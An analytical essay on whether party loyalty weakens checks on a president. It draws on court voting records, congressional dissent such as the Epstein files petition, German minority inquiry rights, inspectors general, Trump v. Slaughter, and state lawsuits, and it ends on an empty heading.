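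The appeals courts look far more partisan, mostly because of Trump's appointees, who voted for his policies 133 times and against them 12 times. Three of them, on the appeals court in Washington, D.C., cast 75 of the favourable votes and 3 of the unfavourable ones. The others still voted for his policies 87% of the time, by 58 votes to 9.

Trump's district court appointees ruled for him only 55% of the time. The blue slip may account for part of the difference from his appeals court appointees, since it let home-state Democrats block district nominees but not appeals court nominees. The two groups also saw different cases, because the government decides which of its losses to appeal and presumably favours those it expects to reverse. O.H. Skinner, a conservative lawyer and former solicitor general of Arizona, told the *Times* that some of the lawsuits were "comically ham-fisted" and that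 about a quarter of the votes by Biden's appointees had also gone Trump's way.

Trump's appellate judges look less unusual in ordinary cases. In *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026) examined 32,771 three-judge appeals panels from 2017 to 2025. Courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so differences in the cases are unlikely to explain differences in outcomes. Each additional Republican appointee on a panel made a conservative outcome about 7 percentage points more likely, whether Trump or an earlier Republican had appointed that judge. Trump's appointees did dissent more often than earlier Republicans' appointees when Democratic appointees outvoted them.

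Over the past century, the gap between panels of Republican and Democratic appointees was small until the 1970s and then grew, much like the gap between the parties in Congress. For the 2020s it exceeds 20 points. Party therefore affects everyday appeals, but they show nothing as lopsided as 133 to 12. That score seems specific to disputes about this president and his powers, where conservative lawyers have long argued for a strong executive.

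### The Supreme Court and the tariff case

The Supreme Court has six Republican appointees, three of them Trump's. By the summer of 2026 his administration had won 21 emergency cases and lost six, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expanded Trump’s power but was unwilling to go as far*. In these cases the justices decide, often without full argument, whether a policy can go ahead while a lawsuit continues. In the term that ended in June 2026, the administration won two and lost three of the cases the Court decided in full.

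SCOTUSblog found that the Court granted 46% of substantive emergency applications during Trump's first term, 31% during Joe Biden's and 67% so far in Trump's second. Epps (2026) relays one reply in *The Solicitor General's Utility Function*, which is that the administration takes only a fraction of its losses to the higher courts. If it picks its strongest cases, it should win most of them. This makes the 21–6 record hard to read as a measure of bias, though temporary wins still matter when a policy, such as firing thousands of federal workers, can't easily be undone.

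Trump's clearest defeat came on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The 1977 law he had used to impose the tariffs lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court held 6–3 that this does not include the power to set tariffs. MPR News' *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's tariffs* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president had to identify clear authorisation from Congress for such a broad claim. That is close to the default rule Levinson and Pildes wanted, but it applies whichever party holds Congress.

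Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law* gives the votes, which the table arranges by appointing president.

| Appointed by | Against the tariffs | For the tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush (R) | None | Thomas |
| George W. Bush (R) | Roberts | Alito |
| Obama (D) | Sotomayor, Kagan | None |
| Trump (R) | Gorsuch, Barrett | Kavanaugh |
| Biden (D) | Jackson | None |

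Half of the justices appointed by Republicans voted against the tariffs, a Republican president's main economic policy. In the Senate, no more than five of 53 Republicans ever voted to end one of the tariff emergencies. The questions were different, since a senator could think the tariffs lawful but unwise, or the reverse. Even so, the contrast is large, and only the justices' votes stopped the tariffs.

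Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told the ABA Journal that the majority supports Trump where he advances the Republican project of recent decades and opposes him where he departs from it. That project included free trade and presidential control of federal agencies, and Trump won on control of agencies. Ilya Shapiro of the conservative Manhattan Institute argued instead that the justices follow the text of the law, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power over tariffs.

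Shapiro's and Huq's accounts both fit the tariff case. Shapiro's fits less well with the Court's decision, on technical grounds, to let Trump freeze $4 billion of foreign aid, because the Constitution also assigns spending to Congress. Huq's account explains the rulings by the views of the party that chose these justices and trained many of them, which do not always match the current president's.

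### What tenure and professional habits add

Life tenure seems to make judges much more independent of the sitting president than of the outlook for which a party selected them. Trump called the justices who rejected the tariffs an "embarrassment to their families" and later complained to CNBC that "our people", unlike the three liberals, "move around a little bit", as Newsday reported. He can back someone else in the next primary when a senator crosses him, but he can only complain about Amy Coney Barrett.

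Presidents can offer younger judges the prospect of promotion. In Klerman's immigration data, Trump's lower-court appointees aged 55 or under voted for the government 80% of the time, compared with 33% for older ones. Age made almost no difference among Democratic appointees, whom Trump would not promote. But the younger Trump appointees cast only ten votes and the older ones nine, and younger judges may simply hold different views. Earlier research found a similar age gap in gun cases but none in cases about religion. If hope of promotion does influence votes, Madison's safeguard is incomplete, because judges who can't be fired may still want the president to promote them.

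Professional habits are harder to separate from tenure, since all these judges have both. One clue is that judges support some administrations of their own party more than others. During Trump's first term, the government won 36% of challenges to agency decisions before Republican-appointed judges, according to ABA Journal's *Trump administration wins only 36% of time before GOP-appointed judges*. Four earlier presidents, from Ronald Reagan to George W. Bush, had won 68% to 84% before judges of their own party. Judges' tenure did not change over this period, but the quality of the government's legal work probably did, and judges are used to demanding reasons and evidence from whoever appears before them.

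Courts also expect the government to tell them the truth, and they normally presume that officials have acted properly. But Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* lists 90 cases since January 2025 in which judges distrusted what the government told them. In another 34, judges raised concerns that officials had not complied with court orders. The marshals who enforce those orders work for the Justice Department, and so ultimately for the president.

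## When members of Congress check their own party's president

Presidents often lose in Congress even when their own party controls it. George W. Bush failed to change Social Security in 2005, Donald Trump failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, and Joe Biden failed to pass the huge Build Back Better spending bill in 2021. Any claim that party loyalty protects presidents from Congress has to account for these defeats.

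### Disagreement inside the majority party

The legal scholar Gregory Elinson (2020) argued in *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* that checks depend more on how well the majority party in Congress sticks together than on whether government is unified or divided. A disorganised Congress may give little help to a president it supports and pose little threat to one it opposes. *The Merits of Faction* develops the argument through attempts to reform Social Security, health care and immigration, and through the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Trump.

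In 2005 Bush proposed letting workers put part of their Social Security taxes into private investment accounts. Republicans held 55 Senate seats and 232 House seats, but many feared a backlash from older voters, and the party never agreed on a plan. Neither chamber voted on a bill. Senate Democrats united against the idea and had enough votes to block it, so ordinary party opposition explains part of the failure.

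The health care case is clearer, because Republicans used a budget procedure that let them pass a repeal without any Democratic votes. Elinson writes that the most conservative members demanded full repeal, while moderates wanted a replacement that would keep their constituents insured. The last Senate version failed 49–51, with three Republicans voting against it. Later that year the party did agree to end the penalty for going without insurance.

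In 2006, the Senate passed an immigration bill, supported by Bush, that offered many unauthorised immigrants a path to citizenship. House Republicans wanted only stricter enforcement and refused to negotiate. Bush tried again in 2007 with a Democratic Congress. Time's *The GOP Spin Wars* reported that Republican senator Jim DeMint accused the president of trying to "ram" reform "down America's throat". Only 12 Republican senators voted to end debate on the 2007 bill.

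In the impeachment cases, disagreement within the opposing party helped the president. Democrats won the House in 2018 but argued among themselves for most of 2019 before opening an inquiry into Trump, and the same divisions narrowed the charges. In Clinton's trial, ten of the 55 Republican senators voted to acquit him of perjury.

These cases suggest that disagreement within the majority party favours whatever happens when Congress does nothing. It hurts a president who needs a new law but helps one who can act alone, because Congress has to assemble a majority, and often two-thirds of each chamber, to reverse the action.

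House Republicans refused to take up an immigration bill that the Senate had passed in 2013, so in November 2014 President Barack Obama announced a plan to shield several million people from deportation without new legislation. Republicans, who were about to control both chambers, tried to stop the plan by withholding money from the Department of Homeland Security. They split over whether to risk shutting down the department, and in March 2015 the House approved the money with no conditions. All 167 votes against it came from Republicans, while 75 Republicans voted with the Democrats to pass it. Congress had failed to stop the plan, though a court had already blocked it.

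Elinson's argument therefore explains why presidents fail to pass laws better than it explains what restrains them when they act alone. Levinson and Pildes had also allowed for party cohesion, which is why they wrote of "at least" two systems. Their account is harder to reconcile with Elinson's further argument, in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (2023), that partisanship results from changeable rules and procedures rather than from a fixed trait of officeholders. These rules make it easier for members to join forces or go their own way.

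Some changes in Congress should loosen parties' hold on their members. Jenkins and Stewart (2024) note that committee posts are worth less now that party leaders write the important bills, so leaders have less to offer or take away. Members, especially Republicans, can also build a reputation and raise money through ideological groups outside the party's control. According to the University of Chicago's *How a party's factions are organized will determine congressional leaders' power*, political scientist Ruth Bloch Rubin found that Nancy Pelosi gained from leading a party whose moderates and progressives were both well organised. Republican moderates mostly avoided organising, which left their leaders vulnerable to pressure from the party's right wing.

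Still, visible quarrels can overstate how many members will break with a president. According to The New Republic's *Elephants United*, counts of likely votes in February 2007 suggested that up to 60 House Republicans might condemn Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq. Only 17 did. By 2025 there was even less dissent. In *Professor Sullivan*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS), Sullivan described a governing party so closely aligned with the president that Trump had "near-total control". The tariff ruling shows that this overstates his control, but the description fits the Republicans of 2025 better than one of warring factions.

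### Loyalty to the institution

A different objection is that officials sometimes defend their own branch, as Madison expected. Fontana and Huq (2018), in *Institutional Loyalties in Constitutional Law*, accept that party often matters more than institutional loyalty. They argue that institutional loyalty still decides some important disputes, and that an institution's design can strengthen or weaken it.

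An institution can build loyalty among its officials in four ways. Rules on entry can select people who care about the work, as competitive exams do for the civil service. Rules on exit can make it harder to leave, so that officials tie their careers to the institution. A clear mandate gives them something definite to be loyal to, and a network of colleagues and outside professionals can make disloyalty embarrassing.

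The executive branch does fairly well on all four, and some of its lawyers have resisted the presidents who appointed them. In March 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft, while in intensive care, refused a request from Bush's aides to renew a surveillance programme that the Justice Department considered unlawful. In 2011 two of Obama's appointees, Jeh Johnson at the Defense Department and Caroline Krass at the Justice Department, told him that continuing air strikes in Libya required approval from Congress, but he continued them without it.

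Congress exists partly as a place for the parties to fight, so its members can't easily agree on a common mission. Members usually hire staff for loyalty to themselves, their party or their ideology, and pay them poorly. Staff who leave to become lobbyists routinely double their salaries.

Even so, Fontana and Huq find institutional loyalty in some reforms of Congress itself. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 cut the number of committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate, so many members lost committee positions. It also gave the remaining committees clearer areas to supervise. Both Democrats and Republicans said that the executive had grown while Congress had stood still. In his history of 42 changes to congressional procedure and organisation between 1889 and 1990, Eric Schickler found that concern for the power of Congress or of one chamber helped motivate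 at least nine.

Nine in 42 is too many to dismiss, and a Democratic Congress passed the 1946 Act under a Democratic president. Sunstein told NYU Law that the 2006 article may overstate its thesis in places, and that seems right here. But reforms of this kind did not require anyone to defeat their own party's president in a current dispute. They were also easier when parties were less cohesive, and Fontana and Huq admit it is "quite telling" that they had to go back seventy years for their main example from Congress.

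The law professor Josh Chafetz is more hopeful. In a summary of his 2017 book *Congress's Constitution*, he concedes that passing laws is a weak way to check a president, because the president can veto them. He puts more weight on powers that one chamber, or even one member, can use alone, such as refusing money, holding officials in contempt and speaking freely. In his view, public support decides in the long run which branch wins a conflict. He rejects Levinson and Pildes's account and writes that members do "on some occasions, care about their chamber's power".

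Early in Trump's first term, events seemed to support Chafetz. *Chafetz and the Separation of Powers* cited the investigations of Russian interference as proof that the party thesis was wrong, and *Congress's Rhetoric* pointed to the overwhelming vote for sanctions on Russia. The sanctions law is the better example, since the investigations were very uneven in quality. The Republican Congress passed it in July 2017, by 419–3 in the House and 98–2 in the Senate, although Trump objected. The law took power from a president of their own party by requiring him to let Congress review any decision to ease the sanctions.

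The new power proved hard to use. In January 2019 the administration moved to lift sanctions on companies linked to a Russian billionaire, Oleg Deripaska. The House, by then Democratic, voted 362–53 to stop it, but the Senate vote was 57–42, three short of the 60 needed. Eleven Republican senators voted to block the president, although nearly all Senate Republicans had supported giving Congress the power to do so eighteen months earlier.

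In *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, a review of Chafetz's book, Huq agrees that members sometimes care about Congress but asks why competing for public support would make them care. Voters may care more about results than about which branch produced them. Also, if the branch that handles the public better gains power over time, presidents may simply have earned their current advantage, and the theory includes no mechanism to restore the balance. Other readers of the book doubted that Congress would use the powers Chafetz describes. *The Constitution of Talk* argues that polarization and the rules of each chamber make many of these powers hard to use, and Krishnakumar (2018), in *How Long Is History's Shadow?*, lists partisanship and short-sightedness among the obstacles.

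### Attacking a president without defending Congress

Opposition majorities readily fight presidents, but they may not make Congress any stronger. Elinson observes that divided government is common but "has yet to yield a sustained defense of legislative prerogatives".

One reason members of Congress may not check their own party's president is that they change their view of the Constitution when the White House changes hands. *Separation of Powers?*, an exchange on the blog The Constitutionalist, calls them "situational constitutionalists", a term it borrows from Greg Weiner. Joe Biden could reasonably see presidential power differently as president than he had as a senator, because his new office had different duties, but members who stay in Congress don't have that excuse. A commenter argued that Levinson and Pildes get too much praise because they overlook how parties once helped the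 constitutional design work. The post's author replied that, in any case, partisan resistance to a president is not a victory for Madison's system when the same members indulge a president from their own party.

Thom Tillis gave an example in 2019. Trump had declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Tillis, a Republican senator facing re-election, wrote in *The Washington Post* that he would vote to end the emergency, since he had objected when Obama exceeded his powers. Less than three weeks later he voted to keep it, saying that the White House was now open to changing the emergency law. Congress did not change it. (Twelve other Republican senators did vote to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed the resolution.)

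Democrats fought Bush after they won Congress in 2006, and the White House told current and former aides, including Karl Rove and Harriet Miers, not to testify about the dismissal of federal prosecutors. An opinion piece in Slate blamed Pelosi, who had removed the threat of consequences by ruling out impeachment. The House held Miers in contempt and won a court ruling in July 2008 that she had to appear. The ruling was a modest gain for Congress, but she and Rove did not answer questions until 2009, after Bush had left office.

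Going to court can also backfire. Chafetz argues that when Congress asks judges to extract information from the executive, it raises their standing and lowers its own. In 2020 the House's effort to obtain Trump's financial records led the Supreme Court to set new limits on subpoenas for a president's personal papers. Partisan use may also weaken impeachment. *Clinton's Impeachment Will Have Few Consequences for the Presidency* warned that Clinton's trial might make impeachment more routine and more partisan, which fairly describes what followed.

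Levinson and Pildes could reply that most people want a president stopped from acting unlawfully and don't much care whether Congress's motives are noble. A subpoena from a partisan committee is as binding as any other. But a check that depends on partisan motives stops working when the same party wins Congress and the presidency, and the next president inherits whatever powers the last one kept.

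Looser parties did produce lasting changes under divided government. Devins describes how Democrats and Republicans of the Watergate era passed broad reforms to limit presidents, including the 1974 law on withheld spending. The nearest recent equivalent is a bill that would have tightened the rules on emergencies, spending and pardons. The House passed it in December 2021, when Biden was president, with votes from nearly all Democrats and one Republican, but the Senate never voted on it. The Democrats deserve some credit for voting to limit a president of their own party, although they wrote the bill in response to Trump.

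### How four Republicans forced out the Epstein files

Congress's clearest recent success against a president of the majority's own party concerned the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. Many Trump supporters had demanded the files for years, but in July 2025 Trump's Justice Department said it would release nothing more.

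Representatives Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to make the department publish its unclassified records. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, did not want to hold a vote on it, so Massie started a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 members, a majority of the full House, sign it. Signatures are public, and members can withdraw them until the petition is complete.

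Three other Republicans, Lauren Boebert, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Nancy Mace, signed in early September. Their signatures and those of every sitting Democrat soon brought the total to 217. The last signature needed came from Adelita Grijalva, a Democrat who won a special election in Arizona on 23 September, but Johnson did not swear her in for 50 days. He said the House first had to return from a recess that lasted through a government shutdown, and he denied that the petition was the reason for the delay.

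The White House used the delay to press the four Republicans. It had already warned that it would treat support for the petition as a hostile act, and Trump was backing a primary challenger to Massie. On 12 November, the day Grijalva took her seat, officials met Boebert in the White House Situation Room. None of the four withdrew their signatures, and Grijalva signed that afternoon. Two days later Trump withdrew his endorsement of Greene.

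By then dozens more Republicans were expected to vote for the bill. On 16 November Trump told them to vote for it. The House passed it 427–1 on 18 November, the Senate agreed without a recorded vote, and Trump signed it the next day.

The final count greatly overstates the House's independence. More than 200 Republicans who voted yes had not signed the petition, and most of them supported it only after Trump gave permission. The four Republican signatures are a better measure of resistance, and they came from less than 2% of House Republicans. Four were enough because there were 214 Democrats. In January 2017, when Democrats had 194 seats, the same petition would have needed 24 Republicans.

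On this issue, unusually, the signers could oppose the president and please their party's own voters, so they were hardly defending Congress for its own sake either. Greene and Boebert had built their following among the voters who most wanted the files. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, only 44% of Republicans approved of how Trump was handling the matter, though about eight in ten approved of him overall.

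The law gave the Justice Department 30 days to release the material but set no penalty for being late. The department released part of it by the deadline and over three million more pages at the end of January 2026.

### One senator and Build Back Better

Biden's bill would have spent roughly $2 trillion on child care, health, climate and other programmes. In November 2021 it passed the House 220–213, with one Democrat against. The New Republic saw the vote as evidence that the party was more united than its public arguments suggested. The Government Affairs Institute's *Democrats in disarray* explains why members in competitive seats might vote for such a bill. Most House members now run only a point or two ahead of their party's presidential candidate, if at all, so defeating the president's main programme may hurt them as much as voting for an unpopular bill.

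Joe Manchin had less to gain from Biden's success than most Democrats, because he had kept winning in West Virginia while Democratic presidential candidates lost it heavily. The Senate was split 50–50 and Republicans were united against Build Back Better, so it could not pass without his vote. On 19 December 2021 Manchin said on television that he could not vote for it, citing inflation and debt. That ended the bill, although in August 2022 he agreed to a much smaller law on climate, taxes and drug prices.

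Later that August, Biden announced the student loan plan. Manchin thought it excessive, and in 2023 he voted to cancel it. He had stopped Build Back Better by withholding his vote, but Biden did not need his vote for the loan plan. To cancel it, opponents needed a majority in both chambers and then enough votes to override a veto.

### What the successful cases share

The table compares these defeats, with approval ratings rounded from Gallup's polls.

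| Case | President's approval | Seats held by the president's party | Who could defeat the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, 2005 | 48% | 55 in the Senate | Republicans who would not back a bill, or united Democrats |
| Immigration, 2006 | 37% | 231 in the House | House Republicans, by not negotiating |
| Health care, 2017 | 38% | 52 in the Senate | Three Republican senators |
| Russia sanctions, 2017 | 38% | 52 in the Senate | Two-thirds of each chamber |
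| Build Back Better, 2021 | 43% | 50 in the Senate | One Democratic senator |
| Epstein files, 2025 | 36% | 219 in the House | Four Republican representatives |

The president's approval was below 50% in all six cases, but that is true of most recent presidents most of the time. In December 2017 Trump's rating was about 35%, slightly lower than when the health care repeal failed, yet no Republican senator voted against the final tax bill. Low approval may make dissent safer, but it isn't enough to produce it.

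Members are more likely to check their own party's president when the voters they depend on disagree with him on the issue. Republican voters wanted the Epstein files released and disliked Bush's immigration bill, and Manchin's constituents disliked most of what Biden did. Russia fits this pattern less well, which is one reason to think policy conviction, and perhaps some concern for Congress, also played a part. Public attention alone isn't enough. The war with Iran received at least as much attention as the Epstein files, but only a handful of Republicans voted to limit the war.

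Narrow majorities give each dissenter more power. They don't supply a motive, and Bush lost on Social Security and immigration with comfortable majorities.

The evidence on whether retiring members dissent more is mixed. None of the four Republicans who signed the Epstein petition had announced that they were leaving politics. Mace was running for governor, and Greene announced her resignation only after the vote. But retiring senators were more likely to vote against Trump on the Brazil tariffs. By October 2025, four of the 53 Republican senators had said they would not seek re-election in 2026, and two of them, Mitch McConnell and Tillis, voted to end the emergency behind those tariffs. Only three of the other 49 did. However, McConnell had long favoured free trade, and Tillis decided to retire just after Trump threatened him with a primary, so he was already dissenting before he made that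 decision.

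## Checks that do not depend on the majority party

The dissenters of the last few decades were too few and too dependent on luck to be relied on. Levinson and Pildes therefore looked for ways to restrain a party that holds both Congress and the presidency. One is to change election rules, which might make the party less cohesive. The other is to give power to people and institutions the party doesn't control, such as the opposition, independent officials or state governments.

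### Election rules meant to produce moderates

In 2006 it was reasonable to hope that new election rules would send more independent members to Congress. A candidate might win a primary with support from moderates if it were open to voters outside the party. Independent commissions might draw more competitive districts, where members would need some votes from the other party.

Later research gives these hopes modest support at best. *A Primary Cause of Partisanship?* (2014), by Eric McGhee, Seth Masket and colleagues, compared state legislators elected under different primary systems and found that the openness of the primary made little difference to how extreme they were. For *Do Open Primaries Improve Representation?* (2016), Douglas Ahler, Jack Citrin and Gabriel Lenz ran an experiment before California's first top-two primary in 2012, giving some voters the new ballot and others the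 old party ballot. They report that moderate candidates did no better on the new ballot, largely because voters couldn't tell which candidates were moderate.

In *Has the Top Two Primary Elected More Moderates?* (2017), McGhee and Boris Shor found more evidence of moderation among winners in California than in Washington, which has a similar primary. But California had also changed its term limits and given a commission the job of drawing its districts at about the same time, which may explain part of the difference.

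Even perfectly fair district maps would probably leave most polarization in place. Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found in *Does Gerrymandering Cause Polarization?* (2009) that most of the gap between the parties comes from Democrats and Republicans representing similar districts in very different ways. The Senate has polarized too, although its members represent states, whose borders are not redrawn.

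Top-two primaries rarely change who wins, but they may still protect an occasional dissenter. Valadao and Newhouse, who kept their seats after voting to impeach Trump, both ran in such primaries.

Another weakness of commissions is that a party gives up seats by using them if its opponents do not. In August 2025 Texas Republicans, at Trump's urging, redrew the state's House districts to win up to five more seats. California Democrats responded by asking voters to set aside the commission's map until after the 2030 election, and about 64% agreed.

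### Letting a minority open an investigation

In Germany the parliament, the Bundestag, elects the head of government, so the government and the parliamentary majority are nearly always on the same side, as they are under unified government in the United States. The sociologist Max Weber argued that a minority should therefore be able to start an inquiry on its own, and the constitution of 1919 gave that right to a fifth of the members of parliament.

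Germany's present constitution requires the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one, and the committee can demand documents and question witnesses in public, as the Bundestag's *Committees of inquiry* explains. A quarter of the US House is 109 members, and Democrats had nearly twice that many in 2025. Under the German rule, they could have opened inquiries into the Trump administration without Republican support.

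This right would have little effect if the majority could then block the committee's work. In June 2025 the Christian Democrats and Greens, who govern the state of North Rhine-Westphalia together, used their majority on an inquiry committee to reject opposition requests for evidence. The state's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW, ruled in 2026 that this violated the state constitution.

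The German rule works less well when the governing coalition is very large. After the 2013 election, a coalition of the two biggest parties held 503 of the 630 seats, according to DW's *No special favors for German opposition* (2016). The opposition's 127 members were 31 short of a quarter, and one of its parties, the Left, sued for stronger rights.

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against it. According to the court's summary, *No obligation under the Basic Law to create specific rights* (2016), the judges agreed that the opposition must not depend on "the good will of the parliamentary majority" to oversee the government. But they would not lower the threshold of a quarter, because the drafters had chosen it after weighing the protection of minorities against the danger of abuse. They also would not allow rights reserved for opposition parties. They reasoned that members who support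 the government have the same duty to oversee it, and that giving these rights only to the opposition would suggest otherwise.

The coalition had meanwhile changed the Bundestag's rules so that 120 members could demand an inquiry during that term, and three of the term's five inquiries began at the minority's request. The change was generous, but it left the opposition relying on the coalition's good will, which it was not supposed to need.

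Divisions within the opposition can cause the same problem. In 2025 Germany's Greens and Left wanted an inquiry into the government's purchase of masks in 2020 under Jens Spahn, then the Christian Democratic health minister. Particle.news' *Greens and Left Launch Confidential Push for Bundestag Mask Inquiry* reported that they were nine votes short and refused to rely on the far-right AfD. They appealed instead to the Social Democrats, who govern with Spahn's party, but were turned down, according to osna.fm's *Masken Scandal Germany's Left Shut Down*.

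A bill in the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, another state parliament, proposed raising the threshold for an inquiry from a fifth of the members to a quarter. That change requires a constitutional amendment, which needs a two-thirds majority.

### The weaker American tools

The minority party in Congress can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to investigate. The GAO gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as requests from its chair, but it has trouble getting records that an administration wants to withhold. In 2001 two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, asked it to examine an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. Cheney refused to say whom the task force had met, and the GAO sued. A judge dismissed the case in 2002, noting that neither chamber nor any committee had backed the demand with a subpoena,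 which generally requires the majority's support.

A 1928 law looks more promising. Under it, federal agencies "shall" give information to the House Oversight Committee, or to any seven of its members, on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. In 2017 Democrats on the committee used it to ask for records about the government's lease of a Washington building to Trump's hotel company. The agency refused, and they sued. An appeals court let the case proceed at the end of 2020, but the Democrats dropped it after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it in 2023, and the justices erased the appeals court's ruling. It is still unclear whether seven members can enforce the law in court. In July 2025 Senate Democrats used a parallel provision, which requires five members, to demand the Epstein files, but the files came out only after Congress passed a separate law.

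The Senate filibuster is a much stronger check. It allows 41 senators to keep most bills from a vote, but it reveals no information. It did not stop Trump's tariffs or dismissals, because they needed no new law. It may even have protected them, since a bill to limit the president's powers would normally need 60 votes.

One objection to all such rights is that they let the losers of an election obstruct the government voters chose. Miller (2026), in *Changing the Rules of the Game Requires Defending Government*, argues that the American system already has so many ways to block a bill that powerful minorities can protect their privileges. Ordinary people often need the laws at stake, such as the Voting Rights Act or Medicare, to protect them against private power. Miller also argues that this obstruction has not prevented a dangerous concentration of power in the executive.

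This argument is strong against the filibuster but much weaker against the German right of inquiry, because a government under investigation can still pass its programme. An inquiry takes up the government's time and may make it less popular, and an opposition will sometimes pursue trivial charges, but voters can judge the charges for themselves.

### Inspectors general

Congress has also placed inspectors general inside the executive branch. Under a 1978 law, they audit their own departments, investigate fraud and abuse, and report to both Congress and the department's head. The president appoints many of them, with the Senate's approval, and is supposed to choose them without regard to party.

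A president may dismiss an inspector general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the required notice or detailed reasons. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee and a longtime defender of inspectors general, joined a Democrat in asking for the reasons, but Congress passed nothing to reverse the dismissals.

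Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule was meant to give Congress time to object, so it offers little protection when the majority does not want to object.

### Independent agencies and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Independent agencies appeared to have firmer protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor*, after Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner.

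The party limit gave the minority party a modest form of opposition rights on these commissions. Minority commissioners couldn't outvote the majority, but they saw the agency's work from inside and could publish dissents. In March 2025 the FTC had two Republicans and two Democrats, and Trump dismissed both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct.

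On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Republican presidents appointed all six justices in the majority. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove anyone else who exercises it so that voters can hold the president responsible for what the government does. Roberts relied partly on Madison, who wanted the branches to be independent of one another but argued in Congress in 1789 that executive officers should depend on the president.

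Roberts also doubted that protected officials would be neutral experts, since freedom from the president may just make them more obedient to Congress. That concern is fair under divided government. But when the president's party also controls Congress, an official who resists the president is probably not trying to please its majority.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the other two Democratic appointees, objected in dissent that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

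The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Trump had already dismissed dozens of such officials before the ruling. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) called the decision a major expansion of the president's control over bodies "once seen as a check on his powers."

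The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the ruling was narrow and found that the administration had not let Governor Cook argue her case. The Court did not settle what happens to certain specialised courts or how far presidents may remove lower-ranking officials.

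Congress could still take powers back from the agencies, or bar a commission from acting without a minimum number of members or a minority member's vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules might leave an agency unable to act. A president could dismiss the minority members and accept that result, which would suit a president who wants less regulation. As Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out, a law reducing these agencies' powers would probably face a veto.

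### States run by the other party

Madison expected state governments to help restrain the national one. In *Partisan Federalism* (2014), the law professor Jessica Bulman-Pozen argues that they do, but mostly for partisan reasons. State officials resist the federal government when the other party runs it and tend to cooperate when their own does. Levinson and Pildes describe a similar pattern in Congress, but a party that loses both Congress and the presidency still governs many states, which have their own lawyers, money and police.

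States can refuse to help enforce federal law and can sue the federal government. Since January 2025, Democratic attorneys general have brought dozens of joint lawsuits against the Trump administration, and California alone took part in about 50 in the first year. Twelve states with Democratic attorneys general were among the challengers in the litigation that ended Trump's emergency tariffs. In October 2025, Illinois sued to stop Trump from using National Guard troops around Chicago, some of them sent by Texas, which has a Republican governor. In December, the Supreme Court refused to let the deployment go ahead while the case continued.

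Republican states did much the same under Democratic presidents. Texas and 25 other states won the court order that blocked Barack Obama's 2014 immigration plan. Six Republican-led states brought the case that ended Joe Biden's student loan plan. By November 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton had sued the Biden administration 100 times.

These checks depend on judges, and so partly on which party appointed them. To sue over a policy, a state must also show that the policy harms it. In 2023 the Supreme Court threw out Texas and Louisiana's challenge to Biden's immigration enforcement priorities for lack of such harm, with only one justice dissenting.

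In June 2025 the Supreme Court restricted orders that block a policy nationwide, and judges have often protected only the states that sued. If a state run by the president's party does not sue, its residents may get no benefit from a ruling that the policy is unlawful.

### What it takes to remove each check

| Check | What happened in 2025 and 2026 | What removing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Trump dismissed about 17 | The president, after notice to Congress |
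| Minority seats on the FTC | Trump emptied both | The president alone, since *Slaughter* |
| Filibuster on laws | Survived | A majority of senators |
| GAO and the seven-member law | Survived, with little power to compel | A new law |
| State governments | Kept suing, and won several major cases | A constitutional amendment |

Trump first removed the checks that a president could remove alone. State governments were the hardest check to remove and did the most to restrain him, although his administration could still pressure them by withholding federal money.

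The filibuster is harder to explain, because Republicans had the votes to end it. Trump urged them to during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, but their Senate leader, John Thune, refused. They had already changed the rules that September to confirm nominees in large groups, so respect for tradition can't be the whole reason. A Senate majority also has to think about when it will be the minority. Republicans lost their majority in the November 2026 election, and from January the filibuster will let them block most Democratic bills.

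## Whether related AI models make the same mistakes

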